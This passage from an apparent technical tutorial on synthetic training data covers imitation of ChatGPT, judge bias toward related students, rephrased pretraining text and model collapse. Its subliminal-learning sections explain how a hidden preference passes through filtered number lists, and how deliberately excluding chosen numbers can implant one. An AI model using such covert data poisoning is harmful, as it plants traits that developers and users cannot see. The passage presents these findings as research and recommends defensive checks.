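In 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, most of which people had shared online. Crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better.

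Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT output | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

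Broad imitation made the models worse at factual questions and didn't improve their programming or exam scores. Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT.

The students learned mainly style from the broad collection. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the trained student 81%. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt agreed 83% of the time. Training also raised the share of answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues think that crowd workers without expertise or much time took confident, well-organised answers for correct ones. GPT-4 showed the same tendency when it judged answers. Some of the inherited behaviour was useful, since the students also produced less toxic text.

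Later training on worked solutions gave better results. In the 2025 experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues described earlier, long solutions made a model clearly more accurate on difficult problems, even when many of the answers were wrong. That student also seems to have copied mainly a manner of writing, but unlike a confident tone, this one can lead to a correct answer if the student already has the necessary knowledge. The 2025 student was also a much stronger model to begin with, so the training data alone doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

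### Judges that favour related students

If a judge model tends to score a certain style highly, it may favour students that learned the style from a related generator. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related. They can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or both can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

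In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two student models on each set of answers, then had the three generators judge pairs of students on two public benchmarks. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate of the student trained on model i's answers when model j is the judge. The bias for a pair of generators i and j is

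PLS = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (WR(j, j) − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ]

where Aᵢ is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j), and Aⱼ is the average of WR(j, j) and WR(j, i). For example, if each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own generator is the judge and 40% when the other one is, the score is 20%.

The table shows the average score of Mistral 7B students across the two benchmarks, with GPT and Gemini models as judges. GPT and Gemini models also generated the training data, except in the tests of inheritance, where a Mistral model trained on the judge's output generated it.

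| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

If two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each wins about 62% of the time when its own generator is the judge and 38% when the other student's generator is. The bias was greater for subjective tasks such as writing than for mathematics, and it grew with the share of the generator's data in the training set, with no clear safe level.

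Style explains a good part of this. In a later test with GPT and Gemini, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so telling a judge to be impartial may not help much. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time.

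The judge should come from a different family than the generator, and its output should not have helped to train the generator. This does not guarantee independence. The scores for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3 were close to zero, so these two judges largely agreed about each other's students. They may share the same preferences, in which case a Llama judge could still favour a student trained on GPT-4o's answers over one trained on Gemini's. This is another reason to compare a judge's scores with human ones. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-4. Adjusting its scores using separate examples reduced its excess errors in favour of related students from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but paraphrasing the answers did not help.

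### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. The best-known experiment works as follows:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells a model that it loves cats.
2. The model continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
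3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but less consistent in open ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5 and 10,000 lists per animal. In the best case with Qwen's usual system prompt, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. It reached 97.9% when the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing. There was no effect for dolphins.

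Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain this. If the student starts from the same parameters as the generator, then under certain conditions a small training step on any of the generator's output moves the student towards the generator, even if the output has nothing to do with the trait.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, worked through a simple version. In their experiments, a trait is a steering vector Δ, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The student starts without one and learns its own vector from the generator's number lists. Its first step is approximately in the direction

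FΔ

where F is a matrix that describes how strongly each possible change affects the predicted numbers. F has no negative eigenvalues, so ΔᵀFΔ is never negative, and the step cannot point away from the trait. It may still point mostly in some other direction, because parts of Δ that barely affect the numbers hardly show up in it. Further training gradually recovers those parts but also magnifies chance errors from the sampled numbers. This is why the usual experiment needs so many lists. When the student saw the generator's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, a few hundred lists were enough to recover Δ almost exactly. With sampled numbers, recovery was still far from complete after tens of thousands.

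### Whether the effect depends on the training method

Most experiments with open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition determines how much it can learn. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when tested with an empty system prompt. The researchers concluded that the effect is a fragile artefact of LoRA.

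*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports it with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. The failures may have more to do with the training settings and the amount of data. Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no effect, while *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that, with settings chosen through a search, students named the target animal almost every time. Failing to find transfer in one setup is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is safe.

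### What the numbers carry

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the connections between a trait and the numbers a model writes are accidental features of the model's parameters, which a student can use only if it shares them. Another possible explanation is that the trait affects the numbers through their meaning. A model that loves cats might write more nines, for example, because cats are said to have nine lives. To test their account, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters and used the altered model as both generator and student. Noise should weaken meaningful connections, but transfer of the trait became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This supports their account but doesn't prove it, since noise might also make a model easier to change.

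Meaning seems to play some part, because traits also spread to related ones. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a generator told to like emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of their 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the generator's own, but chance alone would give about 97%, because each evaluation included 29 other traits. The stronger evidence is that related traits consistently gained more than unrelated ones.

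The steering-vector account could reconcile these results. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" works largely like adding a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the generator as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. A vector that meaningfully changes answers about animals can also affect the numbers in ways that are accidental and specific to one model. Related traits probably have similar vectors, which would explain why they increase together.

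Tang and colleagues tested how much of the signal lies in number frequencies. They counted how often each number came first in the biased generator's lists, then replaced every number in the unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. This removed any information in the order of the numbers. In Pythia models, the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo, another family of open models, they kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies with larger, instruction-trained models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The signal therefore seems to take different forms in different models, and in some of them a large part of it is a measurable shift in frequencies.

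The same study tested whether the student needs to share the generator's starting parameters. The table shows the proportion of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded every control student's, and the median gain among those students.

| Generator and student | Share above all controls | Median gain among these (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
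| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is possible, but when the student trains on sampled numbers, it is usually much weaker than transfer between models that share a base. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. When students learned from the generator's full probabilities, however, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a base model. Removing animal names from those probabilities greatly reduced the transfer, which means the names openly carried much of the signal.

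### Why a content filter is not enough

The filters described earlier remove examples that are wrong, repetitive or off-topic. A list of numbers from a model that prefers cats is none of these, so it would pass. Comparing its number frequencies with those from an unmodified copy of the generator could reveal a change, at least in models like Pythia, but not what the student will learn.

The choice of what to train on can create a preference by itself. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used random numbers that no model had written. They estimated how training on each number would affect a small Llama model's preference for elephants, then excluded the 27% that worked most strongly against it. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Excluding numbers at random had almost no effect, so an ordinary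 filter is unlikely to create a preference this way by accident, but someone could do it deliberately.

A developer should therefore check the generator's system prompt and any fine-tuning, as well as its output. When training on sampled text, using a student with a different base model from the generator's reduces the risk considerably. The support team's small classifier is probably at little risk of inheriting hidden traits if its base model is unrelated to the generator. The risk is higher for a team that trains a chat model on that model's own output, especially if the generator had unusual instructions.

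To test for inherited traits, the team can train a control student on data from the same generator without those instructions. It should then ask both students about subjects outside the task, using the same system prompt as in training, because Nief and colleagues found that a trait may not show up under a different prompt. Most of the experiments here concern preferences for things like animals and colours, so they don't show how readily more harmful traits would spread.

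## Mixing generated and real text in pretraining

The student models in the earlier sections were mostly pretrained already, and developers fine-tuned them on fairly small datasets. Pretraining a model from scratch takes trillions of tokens. There isn't enough good web text to supply this, even with some repetition, so many developers fill part of the gap with generated text. They have to decide what kind of text to generate and how much real text to keep.

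### Rephrasing and writing textbooks

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, distinguishes two approaches. In the first, a large model writes new textbooks or stories, mostly from its own knowledge. Microsoft's Phi models made this popular. Trained on a mixture of synthetic and web text, they outperformed models up to ten times larger with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Cosmopedia, an open dataset of 39 million generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, followed. In the second approach, rephrasing, the facts come from a real document and the generator changes only the form.

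Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used the same 7-billion-parameter model to rephrase web pages and to write textbooks. To rephrase, they prompted it to turn a web page into a Wikipedia-style article or a list of questions and answers. For a textbook, the model read a web page, wrote an outline for a ten-chapter book, and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, so it had to make up most of the book. One outline, for a book about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, listed the Gulf Coast League, which is a baseball league, as one of the team's two main training fields.

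Rephrasing introduces errors too, but usually smaller ones. For example, one source page advertised a car part with twice the cooling area of the standard part, but the rephrased question-and-answer version attributed the extra area to the standard part.

Developers of large models now commonly rephrase training text. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or clear gains from it. Reports from 2026 describe complicated mixtures. *Motif 3* (2026) used about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of them from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, which combine real and rephrased text. Ordinary web pages were still the largest component, and the developers added synthetic question-answer pairs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) separates "semi-synthetic" data, such as altered web pages and corrected solutions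 to existing problems, from tasks and solutions that a model generated from scratch.

### A thousand models compared by loss

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared training on unfiltered web text, each kind of synthetic text, and mixtures of the two. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 collections of other real text, including books, court opinions and film subtitles. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

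For models of a fixed size, they described the results with

L(D) = B / D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β determine how much additional loss there is and how quickly it shrinks as D grows. The researchers fitted the formula to 1-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens. It then predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%.

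The formula helps to explain how a small improvement in loss can save a lot of training. Suppose that D is in billions, B is 1 and β is 0.3, and that adding rephrased text lowers E from 2.5 to 2.4 without changing anything else:

| Tokens of web text | Loss | Tokens of mixed text for the same loss | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.00 | 5.5 billion | 1.8 times |
| 100 billion | 2.75 | 33 billion | 3.1 times |
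| 1,000 billion | 2.63 | 142 billion | 7.0 times |

In pretraining experiments with larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. With one third textbooks, the model overtook one trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but with two thirds it stayed behind.

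In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%. This figure is rough because the search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between, and one third and two thirds gave similar results in the main experiments. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad pages, and a developer who starts with well-filtered text could gain less.

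The poor textbook results don't necessarily contradict the success of the Phi models. Those models were also trained on a mixture of generated and real text, and a stronger generator with better prompts could write better textbooks than a 7-billion-parameter model working from its own outlines.

Kang and colleagues also found that similar vocabulary to the test texts did not explain why the mixtures worked. Plain web text had the most similar word frequencies, yet the mixtures gave lower loss.

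### Twelve ways to rephrase a page

Niklaus and colleagues tested many more prompts and judged the results by the average score on 12 benchmarks. In each run, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student model from scratch on 21 billion tokens. By default, half of these tokens came from the high-quality part of FineWeb, a public web dataset, and half came from rephrased versions of documents from the same source. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did the rephrasing. The scores are low, probably because they were rescaled so that guessing scores near zero.

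| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-quality FineWeb alone | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best web dataset tested | 13.77 |
| Half rephrased as mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Half rephrased as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rephrased as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rephrased as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half rephrased as tutorials | 14.30 |
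| Half rephrased in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rephrased as summaries | 13.01 |
| Half rephrased as textbook-like passages of facts | 11.81 |

The researchers compare everything with DCLM and conclude that most of the older prompts add little to good web text. That is a demanding comparison, because the rephrased text was made from FineWeb text and mixed with it, not with DCLM. Compared with that FineWeb text, the Wikipedia and summary versions also helped, by more than a point.

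Increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion parameters rarely helped. With the word-problem prompt, the student scored 13.80 when the generator had 270 million parameters, 15.31 with 1 billion and 14.76 with 27 billion. The pattern was much the same for students with up to 6.2 billion parameters. One exception was a complicated prompt that has the generator plan before it rewrites, which worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion. Kang and colleagues found a higher threshold. Their students did better with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the generator than with a 3-billion-parameter one, but the 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain and sometimes did harm. The threshold probably depends on the prompt and the measure, but neither study supports using a very large generator.

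Using a smaller generator can greatly reduce the compute needed to produce synthetic data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model generated the 486 billion tokens of the final FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 GPU-hours. The earlier REWIRE dataset, with 400 billion tokens, took a 70-billion-parameter model about 352,000 GPU-hours.

Keeping some real text generally helped:

| Form | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half real |
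|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The difference for word problems is too small to distinguish from chance. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), two earlier rewriting methods, including the one behind REWIRE, also did poorly without real text. Adding real text selected for quality helped more than adding real text drawn at random. The paper's own method, which learns how to treat each document, did better without real text than the other two did with it, although adding selected real text improved it further.

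Mixing also lets developers use lower-quality sources. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of the high-quality FineWeb text with low-quality pages rephrased using a tutorial prompt, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. High-quality pages rephrased with the same prompt gave 14.30.

Finally, they varied the share of rephrased text, this time using SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, as the generator:

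| Share rephrased | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 16.7 |

The best shares were 60% to 80%, about twice the figure from Kang and colleagues, though the scores barely change between 60% and 90%.

### When the more obedient generator does worse

SmolLM2 was the best of six small generators, although it followed instructions poorly. When asked for a word problem based on a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, it wrote a question about who Williams was, with no mathematics. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, only 68% had a complete solution, compared with 100% for Qwen 3. But Qwen's outputs were very repetitive, which Niklaus and colleagues call template collapse. They suggest that a student model soon learns the template and gets less from each further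 example.

Their larger audit makes this explanation less convincing. For each generator, the table shows the number of different openings (first ten characters) in 10,000 word problems, the share of equations that were correct, and the average score of students trained on all four new forms.

| Generator | Different openings | Correct equations | Student score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 57.3% | 16.55 |
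| Falcon 3 | 476 | 71.1% | 15.54 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 61.8% | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 71.6% | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 68.1% | 14.72 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 78.9% | 14.49 |

The first and last rows fit the explanation, but the middle ones don't. Gemma's openings were nearly as varied as SmolLM2's, yet its students did much worse, and Falcon came second with few distinct openings. A more thorough comparison using Vendi scores found only a weak correlation (−0.29) between rigid formatting and student performance. SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting text, which may matter more. It is safer to conclude that correct arithmetic and close adherence to the prompt are poor guides to the value of pretraining text, so developers should compare generators by training small students on their output.

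### Why the best share differs

The two studies differ on the best share of rephrased text largely because they measure different things. To predict books, subtitles and court opinions, a model needs training on many kinds of writing, and rephrased text narrows that range. Benchmarks mostly contain questions about facts and short passages, which resemble rephrased text much more closely.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, provide a good test of this explanation. They trained on the FinePhrase rewrites but measured loss, both on varied text and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. As the computing budget grows, their formula gives a best share of rewritten text of 32% when loss is measured on varied text, 77% on general question answering, and 100% on mathematics and code. The 32% figure is close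 to that of Kang and colleagues, and the 77% figure is within the range that Niklaus and colleagues found.

In their formula, E is no longer a constant but depends on the share R of rewritten text:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The λₙ term is a penalty that grows as natural text disappears from the mixture, and the λₛ term is one that grows as rewritten text disappears. The two values of ρ reflect how well each kind of text can stand in for the other. If neither can do so at all, both are zero and the loss is lowest at

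R = λₛ / (λₙ + λₛ)

The best share of rewritten text therefore depends on the test as well as the data. When a test relies mostly on what rewritten text provides, λₛ is large and the best share is higher.

Roberts and colleagues also count the compute used for rewriting. Training a student with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and rewriting a share R of those tokens with a generator of Nᵣ parameters takes about another 4NᵣRD. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and a share of 32%, rewriting adds nearly three-quarters to the compute needed to train a student with 500 million parameters, but less than 2% for one with 22 billion. This is one reason the best share rises with the compute budget, from under 10% for varied text in the smallest runs.

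They tested the prediction by training 22-billion-parameter students on data that was 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% rewritten text. On varied text, 32% gave the lowest loss, 0.983 bits per byte compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. The student also beat the model that had rewritten its data on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of that model's training compute, so the generator's ability does not strictly limit the student's.

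The improvement varied widely between types of text, however. About a third of it came from program code, and much of the rest from social media and forums. On C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the loss did not improve. The generator had been trained on much more code and mathematics than the student's web text contained, and Roberts and colleagues think that the rewrites passed some of this on to the student. For those subjects, rephrasing may work partly by copying the generator's knowledge, even though the facts are supposed to come from the original page.

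A developer of a general model could start with about one third rephrased text and test higher shares if question answering or mathematics matters most.

### Practice in the form of the test

A student model that has read millions of short questions and answers may do better on a benchmark simply because it recognises the format. The breakdown of the FinePhrase scores by benchmark gives some idea of how much this contributes. SQuAD has questions about a passage, ARC has school science questions, HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a description, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The figures for rephrased text are averages over the four new forms.

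| Training text | SQuAD | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 42.6 | 15.3 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| High-quality FineWeb | 34.5 | 17.3 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Rephrased by Gemma 3, no real text | 43.9 | 21.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Half rephrased by Gemma 3, half FineWeb | 49.2 | 21.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Half rephrased by SmolLM2, half FineWeb | 59.7 | 22.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

When SmolLM2 generates the text, SQuAD alone accounts for about half of the average score's gain over DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that text can match a benchmark's format without being better training data in general. They also report that rephrased text improves knowledge and reading but lowers scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. In the mixtures, though, most of this loss comes from using FineWeb instead of DCLM. Students trained on the mixtures did slightly better on both tests than students trained on FineWeb alone. Scores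 fall below those of FineWeb mainly when the training data contains no real text, and mainly on HellaSwag.

The results for different shares also suggest that format matters. Replacing a tenth of the FineWeb text with rephrased text raised the average from 11.8 to 15.1, about two-thirds of the largest gain from any share. Two billion tokens of rephrased text are more than enough to teach a format, but they are unlikely to add that much knowledge, especially when they come from the same source as the rest.

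Other evidence shows that format is only part of the explanation. The tutorial prompt doesn't request questions, yet the models trained on its output scored 45.5 on SQuAD, 11 points higher than those trained on FineWeb alone. *BeyondWeb* tested style by adding real interviews, customer support text and forum answers from the web, where such text makes up only about 3% of the total. Scores rose modestly and soon levelled off.

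The effect may also depend on the stage of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) continued training an already pretrained 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of real web text, question-and-answer versions of the same documents, or both. The average scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. A model already trained on a lot of text may gain little from the question-and-answer format.

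A direct test would give both students the same fine-tuning on questions and answers before comparing them. If the difference disappeared, it came mostly from practice at answering questions. *It's All Training* (2026) reports such a comparison for SYNTH, a fully synthetic pretraining dataset. A 600-million-parameter model trained on web text produced no valid answers before further training, and afterwards it still trailed the model trained on SYNTH by double digits. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained a student on SYNTH alone, it scored only 10.0 on their benchmarks, well below the students trained on either web dataset in the table. The same data can do very well or poorly depending on the test, so neither result establishes that fully synthetic pretraining is better or worse in general.

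Leaked test questions could also raise the scores. Niklaus and colleagues looked for runs of ten words shared with the benchmarks and flagged 735 documents per billion tokens in the rephrased text, compared with 841 in the source. This shows that rephrasing did not add many exact copies, but searches for shared words mostly miss semantic duplicates.

### When there is too little real text

Most of these experiments had plenty of real text. *BeyondWeb* simulated a shortage with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens. Training on the same 10 billion real tokens twice gave an average accuracy of 45.5% on 14 benchmarks, while 20 billion different real tokens gave 46.2%. Having an 8-billion-parameter model continue half of each passage also gave 46.2%, and plain summaries gave about 46.7%, nearly as much as adding Cosmopedia. DatologyAI's own mixture of rephrasing methods gave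 50.4%.

DatologyAI also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with its data matched one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, 7.7 times faster. The company had rephrased carefully selected documents from a better source than RedPajama, so this speed-up reflects both selection and rephrasing. The speed-up over the rephrased part of Nemotron-CC, a stronger competitor, was 2.7 times. These results are hard to check because DatologyAI, which sells data curation, has not released the dataset.

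Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, studied a more severe shortage. Their students had only a tenth of the real text that standard estimates recommend for their size. Their method, SynPro, alternates between training the student and improving the generator:

1. A 1-billion-parameter generator rewrites every document in new words and also converts it into forms such as questions and answers.
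2. The student trains on the real and generated text until its loss on a separate reference set stops improving.
3. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, then trains the generator to write text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the student at that point.
4. The generator rewrites the documents again, and the new text joins the training set.

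The method estimates how useful a generated text is by briefly training a copy of the student on the reference set and measuring how much the copy's loss on that text falls. A large fall suggests that the student would learn similar things from the text and the reference set.

Yu and Xiong compare accuracy on nine benchmarks with two alternatives. One repeats the available real text until the student stops improving, and the other uses only new real text, with as many tokens as the SynPro student trains on in total. The recovery ratio is the share of the difference between them that a method recovers:

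recovery ratio = (method − repetition) / (new real text − repetition)

| Student | Real text available | Repetition | SynPro | New real text | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 79% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 106% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 124% |

A ratio above 100% means that the rewritten text did better than new real text. The gains vary widely between tests. For the largest student, the ratio is about 42% on HellaSwag and 30% on PIQA but nearly 400% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The reference set was FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, so the method steers the generator towards text that helps with such tasks. The researchers report that FLAN does not overlap with their tests and that the gains persist after further training.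 Even so, the ratio probably overstates how well rewriting replaces new real text for other purposes.

The share of the generator's converted texts that were faithful to their source rose from 34.8% to 96.1% after the extra training. Without the reward for faithfulness, the recovery ratio for the smallest student fell from 79% to 39%, and without the reward for usefulness it fell to 52%.

SynPro's generator was pretrained on far more text than the student, so it could have passed on some outside knowledge. Roberts and colleagues largely ruled this out by giving each generator the same number of parameters as its student and pretraining it on the same 5 billion real tokens. They then trained it to rewrite text using only 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Students trained with these rewrites still reached a lower loss on varied text than the best students trained on repeated real text,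 at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% when there was enough compute for three passes through the real text to 71% when there was enough for 24. On question answering, repeating real text was better up to six passes, and rewriting was better after that.

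## Training on generated data over several generations

Most of the experiments so far used generated text for a single round of training. The student may then become the generator for the next student, because a developer plans it that way or because its output ends up on web pages that later models train on. Errors can build up from one model to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two stages of this model collapse. In the early stage a model loses rare content, and in the late stage its output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. They name three sources of error:

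- **Limited samples.** A finite dataset leaves out some rare content by chance, and the next model can't learn what is missing.
- **Limited models.** Some models can't represent the data, however much of it they see. A single bell curve fitted to two separate groups gives too much probability to the gap between them.
- **Imperfect training.** The training procedure may settle on a worse model than the best one available.

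The first source is enough to cause collapse by itself.

### The simplest case

Suppose the lengths of complaints follow a normal distribution with variance σ₀². The model is just a mean and a variance. In each round, the current model generates n lengths, and the next model is the maximum-likelihood fit to them:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ̂)²

The sample's own mean lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, so this variance is slightly too small on average:

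E[σ²ₜ₊₁ | σ²ₜ] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₜ

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after T rounds

E[σ²_T] = (1 − 1/n)^T σ₀²

With n = 100 and T = 100, the variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its original value. The effect on rare values is much larger. The table assumes this variance and an unchanged mean.

| Complaints longer than average by more than | Original data | After 100 rounds |
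|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1 in 6 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 740 | 1 in 2.8 million |

Most runs end up with less variance than the average, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. The median variance is about 13% of the original. Each run's mean also drifts at random, and by this point its expected squared distance from the true mean is 63% of the original variance.

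Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant across generations, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. It shrinks in nearly all runs, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should therefore be defined by what happens in a single run, since developers can't afford to train many sequences of models and average them.

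The same thing happens with categories. Suppose each model exactly reproduces each hazard's share of its training set and then generates 1,000 complaints. A hazard with a 0.1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from the first generated dataset and about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. With a 1% share, the ten-round figure is about 18%. A hazard that has disappeared can return only through outside information.

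### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. For each 64-token block of the training articles, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. The next model trained on this output and generated another dataset of the same size, and so on for nine generations. The researchers ran the experiment five times.

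When trained without any of the original data, later models predicted real text less well. The paper gives the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous and hard to reconcile with the starting figure of 34. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on model collapse, reports that in the curves from an earlier version of the paper, perplexity rose, fell slightly and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

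In a second set of runs, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But these models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason the drop was small.

The generated text became more predictable overall but also included more sequences that the first model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

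The models generated text with beam search, which probably made matters worse because it looks for highly probable continuations and so removes variety in every round. Repetition isn't the whole explanation, though, because penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

### Keeping the earlier data

In the main runs, each new dataset replaced the previous one. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding each new dataset to all the earlier ones, including the original.

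They ran experiments and also worked out the error for a simpler case, linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. Each round adds n examples, with random noise of variance σ² in the values to be predicted. After T rounds, the expected error is

replacing: σ²d / (n − d − 1) × T

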